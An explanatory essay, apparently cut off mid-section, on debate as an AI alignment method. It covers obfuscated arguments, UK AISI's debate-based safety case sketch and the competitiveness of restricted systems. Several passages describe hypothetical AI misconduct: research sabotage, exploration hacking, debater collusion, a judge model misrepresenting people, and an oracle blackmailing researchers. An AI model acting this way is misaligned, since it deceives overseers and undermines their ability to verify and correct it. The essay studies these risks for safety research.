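# Is AI debate limited to checkable questions enough for safety cases and competitive deployment?

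## What debate training is and why its scope might be limited

Debate training is a proposed method for getting AI systems to answer honestly when the people supervising them cannot check the answers unaided. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a model standing in for one, decides which system won. The judge is usually weaker than either debater. The verdict serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it reward. If honest answers win more often than dishonest ones, enough debates should produce a system that answers honestly.

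*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate training at OpenAI. The paper describes supervision as getting harder in stages. A person can show a system how to label a photograph. They may not be able to show a simulated robot how to do a backflip, but they can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. On harder tasks, they cannot reliably judge the answer either, because it may have a flaw too subtle to notice, and a reward based on human approval then favours whatever looks right. A second system could point out such flaws, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may any criticism of that criticism. In debate, the exchange continues until it reaches a point simple enough for the judge to settle.

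### The debate game

Both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, since neither is required to defend a false one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The game is zero-sum, and the judge picks as the winner the debater who gave the most true and useful information.

The example in the 2018 paper is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, and a judge who stopped there would side with him because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no further reply it expects to change the judge's mind. Nobody discusses the quality of the beaches or the weather in February, and a debater who switches answers partway through, for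 example to Hawaii, loses.

All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path down it. One path can be enough because Bob chooses where to attack. If Alice's case had a weak spot, a strong Bob would have attacked it, so his failure where he did attack is evidence about the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who cannot evaluate a single professional move can still count the score at the end and say who probably plays better. The judge can infer almost nothing from a debate in which Bob plays badly.

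Later versions of the game make this zooming in an explicit rule, which researchers call recursion. The debaters break a claim into subclaims, one subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and the process repeats. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change, where one debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the coder traces through the function. The reviewer then disputes one step that calls an external library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. A human judge can look up the version number in a minute without having read the code.

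Counting primes is a less disputable example of the same point. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob identifies a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until one number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime. This takes about thirty rounds for a range of a billion numbers. The judge only has to do some addition and one primality check, and Alice can win only by giving the true total at the start.

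Debate training depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. In their toy experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters saw the whole image, each committed to a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels chosen in debate. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and a search algorithm with full access to the judge played both sides, so the result provides little evidence about argument in ordinary language.

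### The physics experiments

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran with people in the second half of 2019. People who understood physics well stood in for capable AI systems and debated before judges who didn't have that knowledge. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means available. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

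Free-form debate missed that target even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour. The dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. The team responded by making the debate recurse explicitly into one disputed claim, which exposed a different trick. A debater would say "the iceberg's displacement increases", using "iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending that step but the ice plus its air bubble when drawing the conclusion.

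For this the team invented cross-examination. The opponent may put questions to a saved copy of the debater, taken at the moment the debater made the statement, which therefore has no idea which part of the argument later came under attack. Such a copy cannot pick the convenient meaning. It either sticks to one, and the honest debater attacks whichever step that meaning makes false, or it wavers between them, and the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. (With human debaters the team had to approximate this with teammates or by replaying rounds.)

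One problem remained after these repairs. Elizabeth Barnes was arguing both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that water from one pipe would go farther. She was fairly sure the second argument was wrong but could not identify the mistake.

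### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument" for a false answer. Both debaters know that the argument is flawed, but neither can find the flaw in feasible time. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere and that any given step has a small chance of being it.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes too big for anyone to find in practice. The question is whether it has any prime factors (other than itself, that is). The honest debater runs a test that shows the number to be composite and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues as follows:

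1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two steps is false, but to win it has to say which. A debater who could reliably do that for any X could keep halving the range until it found the factor, which would solve the problem that makes RSA-2048 hard. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains an error it cannot locate. If the judge spot-checks steps, those in the honest proof always hold up, but those in the dishonest argument almost always do too.

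Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular case would defeat debate. Checking the proof behind a primality test is far easier than factoring a number, and an honest debater might get that across, so that failure to find an error would count in favour of the proof rather than its rival. They worried more about the general recipe. A dishonest debater starts with a false answer and finds a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and is about 50% likely to be true given that the answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must support the answer if the judge accepts it. The dishonest debater argues for the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and then defends each of those two steps in the same way.

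Formal logic shows why this works. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both A and that A implies F. If A is true, the implication is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and someone who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which. To defend A, the debater picks another even-odds statement B and asserts (1) that B implies A, and (2) that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both hold. If A is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on B. The debater defends the implication from A to F the same way. There are now four assertions, one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. At the tenth level there are 1,024 assertions and still only one is false, so an honest debater who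 picks one blindly has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

The prime-counting game fails in a related way when both debaters can count exactly only over small intervals and must estimate over larger ones, a case Barnes and colleagues had already worked through. Alice slightly overstates the total and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. Bob sees that the halves add up to too much but doesn't know which one to challenge. Each further split halves the error, so by the time the interval is small enough to count, Alice's figure for it is probably correct.

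Barnes and Christiano said that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, but they had not systematically tried them on other experts. Barnes told the podcaster Daniel Filan in April 2021 that the group had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could get good at making them with practice. She still thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues went further in 2025, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and is probably where some debates will tend to end up. That seems a little too strong for evidence that consists of a handful of hand-built argument trees. The logical construction does not depend on the trees, however, and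 it shows at least that a judge who sees only the debate may have no basis for a decision.

The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments, because the honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. A rule strict enough to reject the obfuscated arguments would have rejected the honest ones as well. Two honest arguments that the group laid out for comparison had around thirty steps each, with less than half of the tree filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the bottom of the tree.

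### What debate could reach in theory

The same setback has a precise form in complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources that solving them takes. In this setting the judge is an algorithm, H, that runs in a manageable amount of time ("polynomial" time, in the jargon). Alone, it can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI system hands it solutions to check, it reaches NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers come with a short certificate. Debate adds alternation. Alice wins on a question q if

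∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, if she has an opening claim x₀ such that, whatever Bob objects (x₁), she has a reply (x₂), and so on until H rules in her favour. With a manageable number of rounds and perfect play, Irving and colleagues showed, this covers PSPACE: every question that a computer could answer with a manageable amount of memory, however long it had to run. They added that the result was an analogy only, and that they did not expect practical systems to achieve all of PSPACE.

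Cross-examination expanded the range of questions that debate can resolve in theory. Without it, a debater can be vague about any object too big to describe in the space the judge will read. Questioning saved copies of the debater fixes the details as firmly as if the debater had written them all out in advance. This extends debate to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Debate could therefore reward a true answer if it had any argument whose individual steps a human could follow, even if nobody could read the whole argument.

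Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. Nobody expected real debaters to have this power. Barnes and Christiano describe the hope that a model could use internal shortcuts to handle arguments that are astronomically long in human terms, and unpack any disputed part for the judge. Obfuscated arguments undercut this hope, because shortcuts that are enough for knowing the answer may not help a model find the bad step in an opponent's argument. They concluded that with bounded debaters, one can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA (Merlin-Arthur), in which Merlin writes a complete proof of manageable length and Arthur, who may use randomness, checks it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) likewise point out that the 2018 framework is limited by the honest debater's need to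 simulate exponentially many steps. More recent protocols try to overcome some of these limits.

Theorists believe MA is far smaller than PSPACE. For debate, the practical difference is that the debater must be able to write down the whole argument, so strategically zooming in on parts of it, which was the method's attraction, adds little. Both sides could submit their full proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human reader look for mistakes. Barnes and Christiano also point out that this leaves out a lot. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to set out, in reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step, because the expert's concepts come from long experience that the argument doesn't contain.

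### Ways of narrowing the scope

Barnes and Christiano roughly divided knowledge into what comes from step-by-step reasoning and what comes from learning patterns in data. Debate helps with the first kind. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is either small enough for debaters to find a single flaw or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. They concluded that researchers must either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find grounds to trust what models learn from data without checking each case. Christiano was already working on the second option under names such as "learning the prior".

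Narrow debate takes up the first option, though by now the word "narrow" covers several restrictions that are easy to run together. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, use all of them at once. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated deployment.)

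A developer can restrict the form of argument. Buhl and colleagues rely on a protocol that rewards only stable arguments, whose conclusions do not flip when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly, and that returns no answer where it finds no stable argument. This directly targets obfuscation, but it does not restrict, among other things, how a debater selects and frames its true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a formal model that a debater can use that freedom to pursue its own goal and still keep winning.

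Restricting the domain of questions addresses the judge's weaknesses. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by how well it fits one's existing beliefs rather than by its logic, and suggested that it may be enough to know which questions people judge badly. The 2025 sketch accordingly covers only questions about AI research and excludes those that call for value judgements. But restricting by domain is crude, because a question about AI research, such as whether one research direction is more promising than another, may still depend on intuitions that nobody can turn into checkable steps.

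The third restriction is to low-stakes deployments, where a small number of bad actions cannot cause unacceptable harm before retraining corrects them. A developer can therefore tolerate some errors that the judge misses. This restriction is separate from whether the questions are checkable, because a claim about a drug dose might be easy to debate even though an error could kill a patient.

The questions that systems debate in training can differ from the questions that users ask afterwards. In the 2018 proposal, the trained system does not debate in use and only states its answer. A developer could therefore train on checkable questions alone and then let people ask anything, hoping that the honesty carries over, or could restrict the deployed system to the kind of question it trained on. The second policy requires a person or a system to recognise, when a question is asked, that it falls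 outside the range. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission, which would build some of this ability into the system itself. They also noted that debate is useless if pleading ignorance always wins.

A system that declines questions is a less capable product. This loss is part of the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Irving and colleagues hoped debate would keep the tax low, with debaters about as strong as AI trained without safety measures. They conceded that developers would be less likely to use debate if it made systems weaker. They wrote this before anyone had proposed leaving whole classes of questions unanswered, which would add a further tax that developers whose systems answer everything would avoid.

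## The case that narrow debate is enough

Debate training could be worth using even if it worked on only some questions. In their May 2025 safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues argue that it can limit the share of a system's outputs that are misaligned, provided the system doesn't deliberately underperform in training. Continuing to train the system while people use it then maintains this limit. A developer who deploys the system only where that share of misaligned outputs is tolerable would not have to establish what the system's goals are or whether training has given it good values.

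The sketch sets out what a developer would have to show. Nobody has built the system it describes, and parts of its argument depend on unfinished research. Earlier sketches relied mainly on test results, for example to argue that a model could not carry out a cyberattack. This was the first to rely mainly on theory about training.

### The setting

Buhl and colleagues consider an AI company that uses a language model internally to help with its research. A developer might ask the model how an assistant that operates a computer should decide which information to keep at hand. The developer might also ask it to test ways of making each module of a large model handle one recognisable subject, so that switching off a module makes the large model forget that subject. Buhl and colleagues expect such tasks to take people 5 to 15 days in 2025, not counting computing time for experiments. They exclude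 questions that call for value judgements, and they assume the system is only slightly superhuman.

The company runs two copies of the model. One is an oracle, which talks with developers about which research directions to pursue and how to design experiments. It cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations to keep questions within the permitted range and to catch attempts at manipulation. The other copy is an agent that does the research in an offline datacentre. Developers send in a question, and for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, the agent can use the machines freely. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

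Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about sabotage by the agent, which might fake data, run a misleading experiment or put a false claim in its paper. Their main argument covers only this agent. The oracle would need a separate argument because it could blackmail researchers or persuade them to give it more freedom. The developer would also have to show that the two copies cannot secretly coordinate.

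### Why honesty comes first

The sketch is a case for honesty, which is only one part of what people want from an aligned system. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explained this choice in its alignment team's *Research Agenda*, published the same month. Many of the ways a misaligned system could cause large-scale harm involve deception, since a deceptive system can hide the information people would need to stop it. An honest system would also be useful. People could ask it whether a plan might cause harm, or have it research the rest of the alignment problem without worrying that it was sabotaging the work.

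Honesty is also easier to work on than good values, because researchers can define it fairly precisely and, on some questions, check it. Other research programmes, including the Alignment Research Center's work and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, aim at something similar, so a solution for one may help the others.

Under the sketch's strict definition, a system is honest if it outputs correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against it as much as a lie does. This makes honesty easier to measure but harder for the developer to achieve, because debaters have to be right, not just sincere. UK AISI lists finding a better formal definition among its open problems. A definition that a sincere but mistaken system could meet might demand less of the debate protocol and of the debaters' computing power.

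### The four claims

To argue that the agent is safe, a developer has to defend four claims, each with its own kind of evidence:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game about as well as they can. The developer needs a proof that good debaters with realistic computing power exist, signs that training has levelled off, and some guarantee that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward.
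2. Debaters who play that well are mostly honest, with an error rate of at most ε′. This takes a proof about the debate protocol and evidence about how well the judges judge.
3. The error rate does not rise past a somewhat higher limit, ε, during deployment. The developer has to show that online training is set up properly and updates the model often enough.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. The developer needs an analysis of how many bad actions successful sabotage would take, and a calculation of how likely the agent is to manage that many.

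All four claims have to hold. Buhl and colleagues state them as simply true or false, but say that a real safety case should preferably attach probabilities. If a developer were 90% sure of each claim and the uncertainties were independent, the probability that all four held would be only about 66%. The claims about drift and harm depend on how low-stakes the deployment is. Most of the theory supports the other two.

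In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025), who co-wrote the sketch, presents this style of argument as a compromise between testing and formal proof. Testing alone cannot cover every situation in advance. A formal proof that a model obeys a specification on every possible input would be ideal, but looks too hard. Pfau proposes proving that a system has some safety property once its training has converged, then collecting evidence that the training did converge. The institute calls this an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that the property is certain to hold given enough training time, good enough human data and a large enough network.

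### Have the debaters learned to play well?

A debate equilibrium is a pair of policies, one for each debater, where neither debater could raise its expected reward by switching to a different policy. A policy covers all the debates a debater might have, so a few badly played rounds don't matter. The claim is only that training gets close to an equilibrium, since it never reaches one exactly.

Training also has to get close to the right kind of equilibrium. The argument for honesty covers only global equilibria, in which no change of policy, however large, would help either debater much. Training can reach a local equilibrium instead. Suppose that Bob never asks about the data behind a chart and Alice has come to rely on this. Small changes to either debater's policy earn nothing extra, so the reward curve is flat and training looks finished, even though Bob would win far more often if he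 asked.

Buhl and colleagues break the claim into three steps. First, the developer shows that a suitable pair of debaters exists. Results about debaters with unlimited computing power don't help with this, so the developer needs to prove that Bob requires only moderately more computing power than Alice (at most a polynomial factor more). Second, the developer shows that training has converged, which is fairly easy to see from diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs.

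The last step is to show that training settled close to a global equilibrium, and the evidence for this is thin. Computers can quickly find the equilibria of simple games in which one player commits to a move before the other and all the strategies fit in a table. Buhl and colleagues cite this as weak evidence that debate training is feasible, but note that the strategies for a debate do not fit in a table. They also say training might take impractically long, because a model that knows something from seeing many examples might need an enormous tree of arguments to demonstrate it step by step.

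Training might fail to find a global equilibrium even if it is capable of finding one. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model actually tries, so a model could conceal a good counterargument by never using it, and training would never reward it for doing so. They say their view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the space for evidence blank. They also have no good evidence against the possibility that training just gets stuck by accident. They set aside gradient hacking, in which a model uses its knowledge of the training process to steer it, because they think a slightly superhuman system probably couldn't do it.

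There is now some reason to take the hunch seriously. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that sufficiently capable language models might resist reinforcement learning in this way. They say this could undermine some safety cases, including those based on debate.

### Exploration guarantees

The sketch needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody knows how to get one. Buhl and colleagues offer several ideas, some of which rely only on the model's behaviour.

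One test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had not been holding back. But the test could miss that she was, because both debaters in the sketch come from the same system, and Bob might keep avoiding certain arguments for the same reasons as Alice, however long he trains.

Another idea is to sample many answers to each question from a second model that the developer already trusts, keep the best, and measure how much the reward rises with the number of answers. This gives a rough minimum for how much a model should gain from exploring. If the debaters improved by less than that in training, the developer would have reason to be suspicious. The developer could also train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.

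The remaining ideas involve looking inside the model, and Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new techniques of this kind will be necessary. For example, researchers might search for "bad contexts", inputs on which a model that normally behaves well would give a different answer. They might also use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates a network's weights to its data and behaviour, to check whether adding some training data would have an outsized effect on the reward. If it would, there is probably something the model hasn't tried.

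This approach is attractive because it replaces a vague question with a more precise one. To rule out scheming, researchers have to define it and then detect it, and neither is easy. Here they only have to ask whether the model could be earning substantially more reward. The same question covers collusion between the debaters. If Bob notices a flaw in Alice's argument and says nothing, he gives up the reward for pointing it out, so evidence that he is giving up very little reward is evidence that he isn't colluding. This works only if the judges reward the right things. Otherwise, more exploration may just produce debaters who are better at exploiting the judges.

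AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to this part of the argument in the comments on UK AISI's online version of the sketch. He thinks practical methods could handle some cases of exploration hacking in models of limited ability, but a method guaranteed to work in every case would have to extract anything the model knows that people can verify. For example, a developer could check a password as soon as the model typed it, but random exploration would almost never produce it, so training would have nothing to reinforce. A method that could extract even a password the model knows would in effect align the model to the goal of telling people whatever they can verify, which Greenblatt considers almost as hard as alignment itself. He also doubts that developers could tell when debaters are good enough, since he expects their skill to keep rising with more training.

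The first objection is strong against a universal guarantee, but the sketch may need only a weaker one, because its claim concerns reward averaged over many debates. A secret that mattered in one debate out of ten thousand would barely change the model's average reward, so an average guarantee would miss it, but it would also add almost nothing to the error rate. The developer mainly has to rule out withholding that affects many debates. The rare errors that remain could still be the most harmful ones, because the system might choose where to make them. UK AISI points to the same gap in the theory, since standard results treat the ε failures as random but a sufficiently advanced model could control them strategically. The developer therefore has to show that even the worst rare errors would be tolerable in this deployment.

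### Process M

Even if training has reached something close to a global equilibrium, the developer still has to show that debaters at that equilibrium mostly tell the truth, and has no answer key to check them against. People can verify answers in parts of mathematics, but they want to use the system on questions whose answers they cannot verify.

Buhl and colleagues get around this by comparing the system with an imaginary procedure, M. A debate follows one path through the tree of arguments, while M expands the whole tree, producing every possible argument and counterargument at every stage. A judge, or a model simulating one, then decides the point at the end of every branch. If debaters split each claim into five subclaims ten times over, the judges would have nearly ten million points to settle, and M would also include every other way of splitting the claims. Running M is therefore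 infeasible, but a debate is supposed to reach the same result with a tiny fraction of the work.

The comparison divides the problem into two questions that need different kinds of work. Irving, who co-wrote the sketch and is UK AISI's chief scientist, asks first whether the full computation and all slightly altered versions of it would be safe, and second whether debate training produces one of those versions. The first question is about people and arguments, and a better protocol only partly helps with it. The second is largely mathematical, and researchers can study it without settling how reliable people are.

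The slight alterations arise because training only approximates an equilibrium, so the system's answers will match M with small errors. Even this approximate match requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. M examines every step, so it would find the flaw in such an argument, but a debate could miss it and reach the opposite result. To address this, Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and Bob assigns them probabilities. They had not yet published the protocol at the time, and they say a finished safety case should contain a proof that whichever protocol it uses approximates M.

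The remaining question is whether M would find the truth. To do so, it would have to meet conditions on the structure of the debate, the judges and stability.

The structure fails if some truths have no step-by-step argument that a judge could follow. Buhl and colleagues think this is especially plausible in AI research, but they worry more about the reverse case, in which step-by-step arguments make a false claim look compelling. In the physics debates at OpenAI, a debater could do this by using one word in two senses, and cross-examination exposed the trick. Prover-estimator debate has no such check. M doesn't help, because it uses judges only at the ends of branches. A judge who looks at one use of a word may find nothing wrong with it, and no judge compares it with the other uses. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.

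M's conclusion also has to be stable, but Buhl and colleagues did not know how to support this claim and left that evidence blank as well. In the same discussion under UK AISI's post, Greenblatt argued more generally that no one has shown that reasonable judgements at the ends of all the branches would add up to a sensible result over a tree of that size. The claim that M finds the truth is itself a hypothesis, and nobody can run M to test it.

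### Judges who are wrong in the same way

Buhl and colleagues expect the condition on judges to be among the hardest to meet. Judges' random errors should cancel out over a long training run, but systematic errors do not. For example, if judges tend to believe whichever claim uses more impressive statistics, training will produce debaters that use impressive statistics.

People could not judge enough debates themselves, so a model would judge most of them. The developer therefore has to show that people's judgement contains little systematic error and that the model imitates people faithfully. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people's judgement with trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare verdicts with known answers, though the result may not carry over to subjects without known answers. In those subjects, they could look for familiar biases but might miss unfamiliar ones.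 Nobody knows how much systematic error would be acceptable.

For the imitation part, the main fear is that the judge model would deliberately misrepresent people, perhaps to help the debaters. The judge doesn't need superhuman ability, so tests might show that it isn't capable of doing this. Buhl and colleagues leave open whether this argument would work for a judge good enough for the job.

People with limited but real judgement can supervise more questions through debate than by supervising the system directly. One of the authors explained why under UK AISI's post. In a debate, people see criticisms that a superhuman system has found, and they may be able to assess a criticism they would never have thought of. They also judge a single subclaim, which is easier and quicker than judging the whole answer.

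A further proposal assumes that some errors will remain. A member of the alignment team described it in the comments under UK AISI's agenda, and the team developed it in a separate post on dodging systematic human errors. Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of queries and nobody knows which. The protocol should then check whether some set of errors that size would reverse the verdict. If the verdict depends on a single judgement, the protocol reports that it is uncertain. If thousands of separate judgements support the verdict, and it would survive losing any 1% of them, the protocol gives its answer. Assuming a 1% error rate is weaker than assuming unbiased judges, but it is still a large assumption, because the rate holds only for a particular range of queries and debaters have a strong incentive to lead judges outside it.

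Wei Dai, a writer on the philosophical side of AI safety, made a similar point in the comments on the sketch. A judge who meets a new kind of question may give a confused answer, or may need to do slow philosophical work that training doesn't leave time for. He thinks this could happen both during and after training. He also thinks a debater's strange new argument might work on a judge like a "jailbreak", an input designed to get around a model's safeguards. Irving broadly agreed with the concern. He answered that the protocol should report uncertainty when a debate takes judges too far from the questions on which they are known to be reliable. He also suggested replacing some human judgements with formal ones. People could check a specification on familiar questions, and later debates could appeal to it. Dai replied that formal theories in philosophy have often looked right at first and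 turned out to be flawed.

UK AISI is trying to get outside researchers to study the judges. For example, in the cognitive science section of its funding programme, it asks whether giving more weight to judges' confident verdicts would improve alignment. Such studies need only people and debates, so researchers can do them before anyone has found an exploration guarantee.

### Safe on every question, useful on some

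Safety doesn't directly depend on the stability condition, because prover-estimator debate gives no answer when an argument is unstable. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it has to reject unstable arguments even when they are true, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. The system can therefore be safe to ask anything but useful only for some questions. If most of the questions a company cares about were unstable, the product would be nearly worthless, even though the safety argument would still hold.

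In the discussion under UK AISI's post, Irving used an example from physics to illustrate how such a system could still be useful. Newton's theory is wrong at very high speeds and very small scales. Suppose that AI systems know the theory that replaces it, but debate cannot get that theory out of them. People still know the range of speeds and sizes over which they have tested Newton's theory. Debaters can show that a question falls outside this range more easily than they can establish the better theory. The system can therefore answer questions within the range and decline the others. Irving calls the result a "capability cap", since the systems know things that people cannot use. He adds that this is acceptable only if people can do without the missing answers, which they might not be able to do in a contest between rival AI systems.

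Dai was not convinced that the example carries over to philosophy. People can see that their philosophical theories give wrong answers to some questions, he said, but cannot say precisely where the theories are right. This disagreement also matters outside philosophy, because declining to answer protects people only from problems the system can detect. Prover-estimator debate detects instability. If the judges share a bias that nobody has noticed, the argument may be stable even though the answer is wrong, and the system will give that answer. "Safe on every question" therefore depends on sound judges, or on a protocol that can detect when they are unsound.

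### Other evidence

Neither the sketch nor the agenda relies on debate theory alone to justify trusting a system. UK AISI considers tests on current models too weak on their own to show that future ones are safe, but expects a safety case to combine such tests with theory. One such test is a honeypot, a staged situation designed to elicit misbehavior from a misaligned system. Researchers could also train a model to have a hidden flaw and check whether debate training removes it, or look for signs of deception in a model's internal workings. Buhl and colleagues say that several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each has flaws.

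The institute has since run tests of this sort. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four frontier models in the role of coding assistant at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed instances. The scenario is close to the one in the sketch, but this result shows what particular models did in a test, while the debate argument is about what training rewards. The two are worth combining because either kind of evidence could hold where the other fails.

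How much the combination helps depends on how independent the arguments are. If three arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand if those chances are unrelated, but could be wrong together one time in ten if they share a weakness. In a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that the practical methods in use at AI companies could all fail for the same essential reason. He returned to the problem two months later with Aleksandr Bowkis and two of his co-authors on the sketch. Their paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al.), warns that people could combine correct research into an overconfident conclusion. Even if no single piece of evidence is wrong, a safety assessment can fail, the paper argues, because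 someone has misjudged how correlated the pieces are.

### What the authors concede

Buhl and colleagues conclude in their sketch that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They call the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap and say they know very little about how serious exploration hacking is. They did not know whether prover-estimator debate avoids obfuscated arguments or whether realistic training could produce models that play it well. They also had little experimental evidence. Most earlier experiments used simple debates with few levels of recursion, often about the same set of reading-comprehension questions, and did not show whether training reliably reaches an equilibrium.

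UK AISI wrote in its agenda that, as things stood, theory predicted debate would not converge to approximate honesty, because honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debate games.

The team also concedes that honest answers may not be enough for good research. Every statement in a paper can be true while the paper as a whole misleads. Pfau described a model whose answers are all reasonable, but which over many queries keeps researchers away from a direction it knows about or prepares a codebase for later backdoors. Debating whether each answer is true would not catch this. The team proposes "unexploitable search", which would make the system choose more or less at random among equally good answers, so that it cannot use the choice to pursue some other goal. Pfau presented this as a problem to work on and had no method to offer.

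The institute plans to close these gaps by breaking an alignment proposal into the claims it depends on, turning the missing pieces into problems that specialists in fields such as complexity theory or game theory would recognise, and funding those specialists to solve them. Many of the solutions would be useful even if debate failed. For example, any method that relies on reinforcement learning has to deal with exploration hacking, and any method that relies on human judgement has to deal with bias. This wider usefulness is a good argument for the research, but it doesn't make debate itself more likely to work.

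UK AISI's later posts on debate cover human error, unexploitable search and prover-estimator debate, but the series lists no revised version of the sketch. UK AISI still names debate among the alignment methods it wants to fund. In the March 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, however, Irving said that the previous year's paper on obfuscated arguments, evidently the one on prover-estimator debate, had turned out to contain a flaw, and that he and his colleagues were revising it. He described the problem as unsolved and said AI developers had done hardly any work on it. He also thought that debate alone would not give high confidence, which would also require some method of understanding the inside of the model. So in early 2026 the claim that good debaters are mostly honest still lacked the proof that the sketch had called for.

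Buhl and colleagues chose AI research as the domain partly because they expected people to have fewer systematic biases there than on moral or emotional questions. In their 2026 paper on automated alignment, however, Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect undetected errors in such work even from AI agents that aren't attempting sabotage. Debate is meant to help people judge this kind of work, so the paper doesn't refute the sketch. But it does suggest that an agent could return only papers that pass as correct, run after run, and still leave its developers wrong about whether their next system is safe.

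## The case that restricted systems will be outcompeted

Suppose a developer closes every gap in the safety case and deploys a system that answers only the questions debate can check. Other developers can still sell systems that answer any question. If most people choose those, the restricted system will have little effect on how the world uses AI.

Several writers have supplied parts of this objection, though most of them were not discussing narrow debate. Put together, the parts make an argument with five premises:

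1. Many valuable decisions have no supporting argument that debaters could check.
2. A system limited to checkable questions must refuse the others or answer them worse.
3. Rival developers will not limit their systems in the same way.
4. The restricted system will therefore lose users, money or time.
5. Its safety does not protect the world from the other systems.

Hubinger (2020) argues in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that a proposal should reduce the overall risk of catastrophe. A team that does nothing cannot directly cause a catastrophe, but it leaves the danger from everyone else's systems unchanged. A proposal might reduce the overall risk by showing other developers how to build safe systems, by helping with alignment research, or by giving its owners a decisive advantage. A system that hardly anyone uses could still help with research, but it would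 be poorly placed to do the other two.

### The questions left out

Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to learn anything a model knows, which is much more than narrow debate provides. They wanted training to reward the right answer to a question whenever a model could efficiently find it, using only a manageable number of human judgements.

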